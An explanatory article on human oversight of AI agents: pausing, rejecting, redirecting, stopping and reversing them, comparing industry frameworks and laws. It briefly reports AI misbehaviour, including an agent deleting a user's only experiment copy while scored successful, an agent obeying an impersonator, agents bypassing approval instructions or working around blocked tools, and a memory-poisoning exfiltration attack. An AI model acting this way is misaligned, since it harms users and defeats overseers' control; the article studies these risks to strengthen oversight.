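# The human ability to pause, reject or redirect AI agents as a design requirement

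## What it means to pause, reject or redirect an AI agent

AI agents are systems that use an AI model to carry out tasks for a person. An agent can change a file or place an order itself, while a chatbot only explains how. Because agents often work with little supervision, many frameworks and some laws call for people to keep the ability to pause an agent, refuse what it proposes, change its course, take it out of service or alter its design. Writers call this ability human oversight, interruptibility or the kill switch, among other names. These names cover acts that differ considerably in who performs them, how long they take and what effects remain afterwards.

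### An agent and its four parts

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that decides which steps to take and which tools to use to reach a user's goal, rather than following a fixed script. The model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs something from a person.

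The post divides an agent into four parts. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness holds the instructions and limits the model works under. In wider usage, the term also covers the code that carries out the model's actions. Tools are the services and applications the model can use, such as email or accounting software. The environment is where the agent runs, along with the files, websites and systems it can reach from there.

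Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, published in August 2025, gives the example of an agent that helps with expenses and finds that a company spends too much on software subscriptions. The company would probably want a person to approve any cancellations. Suppose the company builds this agent. The model reads invoices and login records and judges which subscriptions nobody uses. The harness contains the instruction to cut costs and the rule about approval. The tools are the accounting system and the software vendors' account pages, and the environment is the company network with whatever passwords the agent holds.

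When a model "decides" to cancel a subscription, it only produces text that requests the cancellation. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, builds on the point that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. That program is conventional software, so a person can block the cancellation by withdrawing a password or closing a connection, whatever the model produces.

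### Why acting differs from answering

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that agents can do more harm than other AI systems because people have fewer chances to intervene. For example, if a chatbot wrongly lists a subscription as unused, someone reading the list may catch the mistake, but an agent that makes the same mistake closes the account.

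Errors also accumulate. In the textbook model, each step fails independently with a small probability ε, so a run of n steps is free of errors with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, that probability is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, accepts the formula as a useful null model but not as a confirmed law. Real runs tend to go either fine or badly wrong, and nobody can yet reliably predict which.

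One reason is that errors tend to follow other errors. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs, most of them labeled correct or incorrect at every step. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In general computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of that increase may come from hard tasks, which produce clusters of errors without one causing the next. But when AI judges sorted the mistakes by origin, the share of new ones fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, which is consistent with later steps inheriting earlier errors.

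Faults also tend to occur long before they become visible. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace 95 failed runs back to their first fault. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its first visible symptom was 67% of the run. The exact figures deserve some caution because an AI model did the tracing. If they are roughly right, a person who waits for a visible failure usually steps in after most of the work has been built on a mistake.

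### Five kinds of intervention

Suppose the subscription agent has listed twelve subscriptions to cancel and has cancelled three. The finance manager looks at the list and is uneasy.

She can pause the run, and the agent keeps its list and its place in it so that it can resume later. Pausing doesn't resolve anything by itself, but it gives her time to check.

She can reject the fourth cancellation before it takes effect and let the agent go on to the fifth. Software for building agents offers this control in stronger and weaker forms. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents two for its Bedrock Agents service. In the weaker form, the agent pauses before a particular function and the application prompts a person to approve or reject it. In the stronger form, the service returns the whole function call to the application, which can reject it or change its details, for instance by turning a cancellation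 into a downgrade.

She can redirect the run by telling the agent to leave the legal department's software alone and to downgrade where possible. The run then continues under the new instruction. The harness can enforce a pause or a rejection without the model's help, but a new instruction works only if the model follows it.

She can stop the run permanently. A proper stop prevents the cancellations the agent has scheduled for midnight and ends any work it has handed to other agents, whereas closing the window on her screen may do neither.

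None of these brings back the three subscriptions the agent has already cancelled. For that, she needs to reverse the agent's effects, which is often the hardest of the five. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to an earlier point would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent also does not undo what it did in the outside world. Wang and colleagues point out that under current rollback software, a restored agent can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. If the subscription agent were restored to the start of its list, it would have no record of the first three cancellations, and her accounts with those vendors would still be closed.

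Casper and colleagues group pausing, redirecting, stopping and reversing an agent under interruptibility, which means that people can safely do these things at any point and the agent cannot tamper with the means. They treat approval and refusal separately, as part of human oversight. The division makes sense in engineering terms because refusing a proposal requires a checkpoint before the action, while interrupting requires a way to intervene during a run, and a product can have one without the other.

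### Four levels at which people intervene

The manager's choices so far concern a single action or run. People can also intervene in a whole deployment or in the design. Whether someone can do so depends on their role. The developer builds the model or agent, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it tasks. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Level | In the subscription example | Who can act | How fast |
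|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Refuse one cancellation | The user, or an approver whom the deployer names | Seconds; longer if the agent waits |
| One run | Pause, redirect or stop tonight's job | The user or the deployer's staff | Seconds to minutes |
| A deployment | Withdraw the agent from the company, or from every customer | The deployer, the developer, or a public authority by order | Minutes to days |
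| The design | Take away the cancelling tool, or retrain the model | The deployer for permissions and tools, the developer for the model; an authority can demand changes | Minutes for a permission, weeks or months for a model |

Interventions at higher levels have wider effects and are less selective. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so, as Perez recounts, it withdrew both models from everyone. The withdrawal took hours, and according to a headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The redesign took most of three weeks, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the method of bypassing its safeguards that had prompted the order.

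The levels also differ in who controls them. A user can refuse a cancellation but cannot retrain the model. That is up to the developer, who may never see the run. According to Perez, the developer, the deployer and the operator of the computing infrastructure can each stop only part of an agentic system. Casper and colleagues assign the job of undoing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment in which it ran.

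### Approving each step, or watching and stepping in

A person can oversee a single run in two basic ways. With a human "in the loop", the agent stops at an approval gate and waits for a decision. With a human "on the loop", the agent keeps working while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong.

Gates and monitoring differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the manager is absent, a gate keeps the agent from cancelling any of the twelve subscriptions, whereas under monitoring the agent cancels them all. Gates therefore suit actions that are hard to undo, and the person doesn't have to act faster than the agent to stop it.

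But users can tire of approval prompts. Anthropic lets users set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", and reports that when a task needs dozens of approvals, users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts. This is approval fatigue. If users approve everything without checking, the agent in effect acts freely while nobody watches. To address this, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a Plan Mode, in which the agent shows its full plan and the user edits and approves it once before the agent acts. The manager would read one list of twelve actions instead of answering twelve prompts. But the plan she approves reflects only what the agent knows at the start. If a vendor's page reveals halfway through that cancelling also deletes five years of records, the approved plan does not cover it, and she again depends on the agent to ask or on someone to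 be watching.

### The price of an interruption

Every interruption reduces the autonomy that makes an agent useful. Anthropic calls the balance between autonomy and oversight "a central tension in agent design". Josephine Teo, speaking as a minister in Singapore, similarly said in an opening keynote that agents' autonomy makes them both useful and riskier. The manager would save little work if she had to approve every invoice the agent opened, but if she approved nothing, she would learn of a bad cancellation only after someone could no longer log in.

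*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which sets out five levels, treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. A company can run a very capable model under narrow permissions. By default, Claude Code, as Anthropic described it in 2025, reads files freely but asks before changing anything. Under the same rule, the subscription agent would read invoices freely but ask before cancelling a subscription. That seems about right, because a mistaken reading does little harm until the agent acts on it.

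### Six conditions for a successful intervention

To intervene, a person must notice the problem, understand it, have the authority to act, have a means that works, act in time, and leave a safe state behind. All six conditions are necessary, so a system with a working stop button can still fail if any of the others is missing. Perez addresses many of the same issues through four questions about any stop: what is technically possible, who may order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts.

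It is hard to notice when an agent has gone wrong. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the last step looked correct on its own. An agent can also do damage in a run that is scored as a success. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room, and its task was still scored as solved.

Understanding an agent's action means knowing enough to judge it. An agent may correctly report that nobody has opened a program for ninety days, when only the accountants know that they need it every January. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They write that guidelines tell users to review and double-check, but the mechanisms for doing so effectively are virtually absent. This is a position paper based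 on earlier research into automation.

An agent can be too strict or too lax about whose instructions it accepts. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system. In a documented case of the opposite failure, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

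An effective way to pause, reject or redirect an agent has to operate from outside the model. If the stop button just sends the subscription agent a message asking it to stop, the agent stops only if the model complies. Withdrawing the agent's passwords works whether or not the model complies, provided that every other agent it has passed work to also loses access.

Delay makes an agent's mistakes harder to correct, because later steps build on earlier ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a study of where agents break down, reports that recovery options shrink as a run goes on. A stop control also helps only if someone uses it, which Perez illustrates with an escalator accident. In February 2026, a man fell and became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston. The hazard was plain and anyone could press the marked stop button, yet riders passed him for more than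 twenty minutes before an employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The button was available both times, though two incidents prove little about the campaign's effect.

The last condition concerns the state that a stop leaves behind. Cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause the release its operators feared, so they shut it down in a fixed order. Machinery standards also distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled wind-down. Stopping an agent can require the same care. If the subscription agent is moving a department's files out of a storage service before closing the account, an immediate stop may leave half the files in each place and the account still scheduled to close at midnight.

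## What published frameworks for trustworthy agents ask for

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (December 2023) addresses the problem of half-finished work. In its example, an agent is arranging a meeting of five people and has sent only two invitations when someone shuts it down. The paper suggests that such an agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that tells the two invitees that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not happen. Following this advice, the subscription agent would set up a notice before moving the first file, so that the department would know where its files were if someone interrupted the move.

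Companies, standards bodies and governments have since published many more frameworks for agents. The ones compared here are voluntary, unlike Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The frameworks differ in which interventions they cover, whom they address and how precise they are.

### From an off switch to a set of interventions

OpenAI defines interruptibility as the ability to "turn an agent off". A user could withdraw one kind of access, such as financial credentials, or shut the agent down completely. Stopping an agent should also stop every sub-agent it has started to do part of its work. Because a user may be unwilling or unable to act, OpenAI also wants the deployer and the operator of the data center or chips to be able to stop the agent. It says these parties could share responsibility for harm they could have stopped.

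OpenAI words its proposals tentatively. It says deployers "could be required" to offer a graceful shutdown, and that it "could be" an important principle that an agent cannot obstruct a shutdown. It allows for exceptions, such as an agent helping in a life-threatening emergency, and leaves open whether an agent should ever be able to prevent its own termination.

In its August 2025 framework, Anthropic adds that people should be able to redirect agents and keep control over how they pursue their goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. Claude Code shows a running checklist of planned actions, which the user can question or adjust while it works. The April 2026 sequel keeps the same five principles (human control, alignment with people's expectations, security, transparency and privacy) and describes how Anthropic also trains the model by putting it in ambiguous situations and rewarding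 it for pausing to ask rather than assuming.

Both documents mostly describe what one company does in its own products, so they set few duties for anyone else. Anthropic acknowledges in the sequel that users no longer see a single thread of actions when several sub-agents work in parallel, and that it is still exploring how people should follow and steer such work. OpenAI asked in 2023 that the original user be able to shut down every sub-agent, but this is hard to do well if the user can't see what each one is doing.

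The 2026 Singapore Consensus has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, built on ten principles, each with its own duties. Principle 8 uses "interruptibility" in the wider sense introduced earlier, which covers pausing, redirecting and reversing as well as stopping. Principle 10, human oversight, is based on the premise that nobody can approve every action in a long run. It calls instead for human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. The methods include approval before an action, monitoring during a run, batch review of actions, and oversight assisted by other AI systems.

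| Who | Principle 8: interruptibility | Principle 10: human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Build stop and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, as system privileges. Let people redirect a run without ending it. Offer graded responses, from slowing and pausing through isolation to termination. | Build the interfaces for oversight and the points at which the agent must pause and ask. Use records of the agent's performance to decide when to relax approvals. |
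| Deployer | Set thresholds for intervening that suit the setting and match the severity of the problem. | Choose the mix of oversight methods, and fit intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. |
| Whoever runs the environment | Reverse the agent's effects where necessary, as well as halting it. | Keep oversight coherent when agents work across organizations or hand work to sub-agents. This duty falls to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. |

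The duty to reverse effects is the most ambitious of these and the hardest to assign. According to the companion report, it may fall to the deployer, the platform provider or both. In the subscription example, that means the company and perhaps its cloud host. Neither can reopen an account that a software vendor has closed, and the vendor has no duty under the principle unless it counts as running the environment. To meet the duty, the company would have to arrange reinstatement with its vendors before it let the agent cancel anything.

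### When an agent has to ask

OpenAI gives a large, irreversible financial transaction as an example of a decision that needs approval. It says that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval first. It also proposes a time-out, under which an agent periodically stops until a person has reviewed its work and authorized it to continue.

The most detailed guidance on approvals comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to organizations that deploy agents, suggests four kinds of trigger for an approval gate:

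- **High stakes.** The agent is about to edit sensitive data, make a final decision in a field such as health care or law, or do something that may create legal liability.
- **Irreversibility.** The agent is about to delete data permanently, send a message or make a payment.
- **Unusual behavior.** The agent opens a database outside its work, for example, or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
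- **The user's own limits.** A user might ask to approve any purchase above a certain amount.

A cancellation that deletes a department's records would count as irreversible. If the subscription agent opened the personnel files, that would count as unusual behavior, even though reading a file changes nothing. Including unusual behavior improves on a rule that only separates reading from writing, because an odd read can be the earliest sign that a run has gone wrong.

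IMDA also distinguishes forms of approval. A yes or no is enough for simple actions, while letting the approver make edits suits a plan. For high-risk actions, a company can require the approver to write down a reason. The system should refuse an action by default if the approver cannot be reached or no approval policy covers the action.

In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a company that automates business processes, turned such criteria into rules. It scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now resolves about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings and live systems.

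The weak point in the 60% group is requests for access. Dayos classes these as fully reversible, and the only person who confirms the agent's proposal is the employee who made the request. A reviewer checks a sample biweekly. Dayos can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but by then the employee may already have read the documents. Whether an action counts as reversible depends on which of its effects are considered, and IMDA leaves that judgment to the deployer.

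Approval records can also mislead companies that use them to decide whether to give an agent more freedom. Under Principle 10, a good record is a reason to relax approvals, but IMDA warns that approvers who hardly ever reject or change anything may be approving without reading. If the finance manager approves 200 cancellations in a row, the agent may be reliable, or the manager may have stopped looking. IMDA's second indicator, the time each review takes, helps distinguish the two. Checking a sample of the cancelled accounts would help more, because it measures the agent's work directly.

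IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) applies this advice to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that had few built-in security controls and spread quickly after its release in November 2025. The study recommends enforcing approvals through the surrounding system where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask. Kill switches, logging and limits on outgoing connections should sit in separate infrastructure that the agent cannot reach or modify. The deployer should test these controls, including what the agent does when a person refuses. For example, an agent told to clean up a folder should pause, show what it plans to delete and wait.

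### Requirements for whole systems and for models

Some frameworks address a whole system rather than single actions. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, covers AI of every kind. Item MANAGE 2.4 asks organizations to have mechanisms and assigned people to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. Superseding a system means replacing it, which a company can do only if it has kept an alternative. In the subscription example, someone in finance would still need to know how to review software licenses by hand.

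China's TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, released version 2.0 of its AI safety framework on September 15, 2025. The framework gives guidelines and technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. It recommends mechanisms against loss of control, such as "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations" (translation quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, 2025). An appendix on trustworthy AI adds that people should make the final decision at critical stages.

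Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, sets out how the company's own models should behave. According to THE Journal's article that month, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent managing subscriptions would therefore have to report failure if its cancellation tool were blocked, even if it could cancel by emailing the vendor. OpenAI had described that kind of workaround in 2023, when it noted that an agent barred from an action could email a person and persuade them to take it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

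### The frameworks side by side

The table uses the levels from the previous section: one action, one run, a deployment, and the design.

| Framework | Interventions | Level | From whom | When operation may resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Approve or reject; stop; withdraw one kind of access | Action, run | Mainly the deployer; also the developer, the user and the data center operator | After a time-out, once a person reviews and reauthorizes |
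| Anthropic, 2025–26 | Approve or reject; edit a plan; redirect; stop | Action, run | Anthropic, in its own products | When the user approves or answers; no condition after a stop |
| Singapore Consensus, Principles 8 and 10 | Approve or reject; pause; redirect; stop; reverse | Action, run | Developer, deployer, whoever runs the environment | At an approval gate, after an explicit, recorded decision; no condition after a stop |
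| IMDA, model framework | Approve, reject or edit; pause; stop; take offline; review changes | All four | Mainly the deployer | After a serious alert, once a person has assessed it |
| IMDA, OpenClaw study | Approve or reject; kill switch | Action, run | Whoever deploys OpenClaw | A separate advisory covers restarts after a compromise (see below) |
| TC260, version 2.0 | Circuit breaker; one-click control; final human decision | Not specified in these provisions | Not specified in these provisions | No condition in these provisions |
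| NIST, MANAGE 2.4 | Replace, disengage or deactivate | Deployment | The organization responsible for the system | No condition in the item itself |
| Microsoft, draft code | Accept shutdown; fail rather than break rules | Design of the model | Microsoft | Not reported |

### How far the frameworks agree

Casper and colleagues say the companion report maps where independent actors have arrived at similar answers. The frameworks agree on some points. OpenAI, Anthropic, IMDA and the Singapore Consensus call for a person to decide before an agent does something irreversible or high-stakes, and all four warn of approval fatigue. OpenAI, IMDA, Microsoft and the Consensus state that an agent should not resist being shut down.

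Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* maps common proposals for overseeing agents to a framework of 37 principles. It finds that the framework already names the proposed controls, including kill switches and approval gates.

But these actors are less independent than the description suggests. The Singapore Consensus had IMDA staff on its steering committee and secretariat, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it. IMDA's model framework draws on Anthropic's engineering advice, and the companion report draws on all three. Agreement among people who read and advise one another is good evidence that they share a professional view, but much weaker evidence that the view is right.

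Some of the agreement among the frameworks also comes from paraphrases that make them sound stricter. According to the companion report, OpenAI holds that agents must be architecturally incapable of obstructing their own shutdown. OpenAI's text offers this only as a possible principle, and it relies partly on the agent's motives by suggesting that graceful shutdown on request be one of the system's primary goals. That is a weaker safeguard than a stop that works whether or not the model complies. The companion report also says that TC260 mandates circuit breakers for highly autonomous operations, but Carnegie describes them as a suggestion for extreme situations.

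The frameworks also use the same terms for different requirements. "Interruptibility" means switching off in OpenAI's paper and four separate abilities in the Singapore Consensus, so a product with only a stop button could satisfy the first and fail the second. "Circuit breaker" is just as ambiguous. OpenAI's paper uses it for an automatic halt when some indicator crosses a threshold, as on a stock exchange. TC260 lists circuit breakers next to one-click control, which suggests that a person triggers them, but the quoted passage doesn't specify who or what does. It is also unclear whether the agent then restarts on a timetable, as trading usually does, or stays off until someone resets it, as with a household circuit breaker.

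The frameworks differ most on when a person is entitled to intervene. Under the Singapore Consensus and OpenAI's paper, the finance manager who felt uneasy about the list of cancellations should be able to stop the agent at any time, for any reason. MANAGE 2.4 applies once the agent's performance or results depart from its intended use, which she has not yet established. TC260's emergency mechanisms are for extreme situations, and hers is not one. A company could fully comply with either of these last two provisions and still give her no way to act on a hunch.

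### What most of them omit

Most of the frameworks are much clearer about stopping an agent than about restarting it. At an approval gate, the agent continues when the person agrees. But after a stop or a withdrawal, someone has to decide whether the cause is gone, and few of the frameworks specify who decides or what evidence they need.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* gives the clearest rule. It tells users to rebuild a compromised agent's environment from a known good version rather than just restart it, and to extend the recovery to the agent's stored memory and connected services where relevant. IMDA's OpenClaw study explains why a restart may not be enough. An attacker can plant one harmless-looking instruction to gather all financial data in one place, and another to copy any such collection to an outside backup. The agent stores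 both, then weeks later combines them and sends the data out. Pausing the agent and resuming it from the same point would leave both instructions in its memory, so the attack would continue.

IMDA's advice on changes comes closest to a rule for returning an agent to service after an ordinary fault. A small change to the instructions can get a light review, while a new model or a change in the agent's autonomy may need a full one. NIST's playbook, a separate set of suggestions for using its framework, also recommends setting criteria for putting an updated system back into service, but neither IMDA nor NIST supplies the criteria. Developers' promises to withhold dangerous models mostly concern whether to release a model in the first place.

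OpenAI, Anthropic, IMDA's model framework and the Singapore Consensus also set no limit on how long a stop may take to work. A stop that took ten minutes would still count as one, even if the subscription agent made every remaining cancellation in that time.

The frameworks also offer little to people who neither use nor deploy the agent. IMDA asks for users to have a human contact if an agent malfunctions. OpenAI goes further and asks when an outsider should have the right, or even the obligation, to shut down someone else's agent, but it does not answer. An employee in the legal department who is about to lose her software is such an outsider, and few of these provisions give her any part in stopping the agent.

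The companion report's controls are for agents that malfunction or that someone compromises or misuses. By its own account, it does not cover agents that work exactly as engineered while effectively pursuing misaligned goals. Microsoft's draft comes closer to that problem because it concerns what a model is disposed to do. It is also the only document in the table that its publisher had not yet used.

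### Whether anyone can check

Critics can fairly object that a principle such as "humans should retain control" is compatible with almost any product. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) argue more mildly that established frameworks, including NIST's, set objectives and requirements but don't prescribe a unified way to govern an agent's growing autonomy while it runs. Their proposal adds activity records, escalation rules and approval workflows.

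In an example from Cheng and colleagues, which is an illustration and not a tested deployment, an email agent must get approval after it drafts a message. A language model reads the activity log to judge when approval is due. If the model misses that point, nobody receives a request. IMDA seems right to prefer fixed rules to a model's judgment here. That preference would rule out this design for any action that matters.

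Several of the duties above are specific enough to test in an afternoon, although the objection is strong against general statements of principle. To test default refusal, the company could take the approver's account offline, tell the subscription agent to cancel a dummy subscription, and check whether the subscription stays active. It could also tell the agent to disable its own kill switch, which should be impossible if the switch is on separate infrastructure. Stopping the main agent while a sub-agent has a cancellation scheduled for midnight would show whether the stop also reaches the sub-agent. Each test has a clear pass or fail result and doesn't require a theory of meaningful control.

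Other duties are harder to define precisely. The Singapore Consensus asks deployers to set thresholds proportionate to the severity of an anomaly, and two careful companies could set very different ones. IMDA's override rate is easy to measure, but IMDA gives no figure below which a company should worry. A universal figure would probably be wrong, since people approving a good agent's actions should reject few of them. A framework that covers both a coding assistant and a payroll system has to be somewhat vague. The vagueness would do less harm if deployers had to write down their own thresholds in advance, so that others could at least hold them to those.

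Specific wording also doesn't guarantee that anyone has built a test. LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI assessments, breaks IMDA's text down into 18 risks and 94 controls in *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Some of the 94 are repeats, and human approval at significant checkpoints appears under at least six of the risks. The entry in the layer meant for pass-or-fail evaluations reads "No evaluation mapping defined yet."

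Anthropic reports a similar gap among developers. There is no rigorous, standard way to compare how reliably agents signal uncertainty, and each company that tests for this uses its own methods, without independent verification. A company choosing between two subscription agents would have to trust what their makers report or run its own tests.

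## What laws and bills require

A few legislatures have passed laws with requirements like those in the voluntary frameworks, and others are considering similar bills. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, has the most detailed rules on human oversight.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that puts a system on the market under its own name (usually the developer), must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The deployer must then assign overseers who have the competence, training and authority for the job. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable those overseers to:

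- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

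Three of these points concern what the overseer knows, so a working stop button alone does not satisfy the article. Disregarding an output amounts to rejecting it. No point specifically covers redirecting a running agent. Redirecting could count as intervening, but the article requires the ability to intervene "or" interrupt, so a provider could argue that a stop button meets that requirement.

The article is better suited to systems that give advice than to systems that act. An overseer can reverse a credit score by setting it aside. But if an agent closes an account with a software vendor, the article doesn't specify who must be able to reopen it. The Act also doesn't define a safe state or, as Perez points out, describe how a system reaches one.

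### Which agents count as high-risk

The EU AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, not by how autonomously they act. It treats two groups as high-risk. The first is products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, and their safety components, if they need an independent assessment before sale. The second is listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. An agent that screens job applicants or scores borrowers would normally be high-risk.

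The subscription agent would not, because managing software licenses isn't on the list. If the company also had it use the login records to report which employees do little work, it would, because monitoring and evaluating employees is on the list. The Act exempts some minor tasks in the listed areas, but never a system that profiles people, as this one would.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

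### Suspending a system and withdrawing a model

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must itself suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. But the provider writes the instructions, and Perez observes that the Act gives the deployer no independent means of finding the risks that remain.

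A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk also takes over the provider's duties, including the duty to build the controls. In the example, the company that turned its subscription agent into a monitor of its staff would have to ensure that overseers can interrupt the agent, even if another firm built it and runs the model. That firm may have to give the company information and reasonable technical access, but the Act requires this help for proving compliance, not for stopping the system.

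A national authority that finds that a system presents a risk can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, and can allow up to 15 working days for this. Recall can include disabling a system already in use, so the authority can eventually have a running system shut down, but it cannot order anyone to press the stop button that Article 14 requires.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which most agents are built on. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

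### Seven binding laws among forty instruments

Perez compared these provisions with others in a survey of forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services. The survey covers national and regional laws, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks. It leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only prohibit a kind of output. Seven of the forty instruments had a binding stop requirement, meaning that they gave a public authority the power to order a halt, gave a private party the duty to carry one out, or required the capacity to halt.

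| Law | What triggers a stop | Who stops it or orders the stop | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An overseer's judgment; a deployer's or provider's suspicion; an authority's finding | Overseer, deployer, provider; authorities for market measures | A running system; a system's or model's availability |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to life or body | Head of any central government agency | A running system |
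| Vietnam, Law on AI | A serious incident; for older systems, a risk of serious harm | Developer and provider; state agency | A running system; its availability |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | A breach of safety duties | Minister of Science and ICT | The company's provision of the system |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal content; refusal to correct a violation | Provider; regulators | The content; the service |
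| China, measures on human-like AI services (2026) | A major security threat; refusal to correct a violation | Provider; regulators | The service |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A licensee disables the label that marks content as AI-generated | Provider, within 96 hours; public attorneys can sue | That licensee's use |

The count of seven out of forty understates how common laws with a binding stop are. Thirteen of the forty entries are US state laws on companion chatbots, and others are company frameworks, which could not have bound anyone. If the chatbot laws are counted as one entry, the list has sixteen national and regional entries, seven of which contain a binding stop. The list also omits sector laws, which lowers the count. Texas law, for instance, requires officials to suspend, cancel or restrict an automated vehicle's authorization when the vehicle is not in safe operational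 condition.

Perez finds that only the EU Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four provide for cutting off a service or one customer's use of it, so an agent that has already started a task may continue.

### Emergency shutdown in Korea and Vietnam

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for "emergency shutdown" since 2020. The head of any central government agency can ask a company that develops, uses or provides the technology to activate the shutdown when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build in such a shutdown, and a company that never built one could presumably claim good cause. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no dedicated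 body behind it, would work in a real emergency.

Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, doesn't fix this. It lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. It mentions the older law's emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement the shutdown.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 1, 2026, divides responsibility for handling serious incidents more fully than any other national law in the survey. After such an incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help fix the system. A state agency can require suspension or recall when necessary.

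Most of these powers apply only after an incident. The exception is for systems that were already running when the law took effect. They have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance, and during that time the authority can have a system suspended or shut down if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm. That seems the better trigger, since the authority can act before anyone is hurt, but the provision expires in 2027.

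### What no law in force settles

Stopping an agent is harder when different firms control its model, harness and tools. According to Perez, no instrument provides for a halt at several of these points at once or sets the order of the steps. No law in force covers the deployed agent's servers, chips or power supply. The EU Act specifies who must notify whom but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

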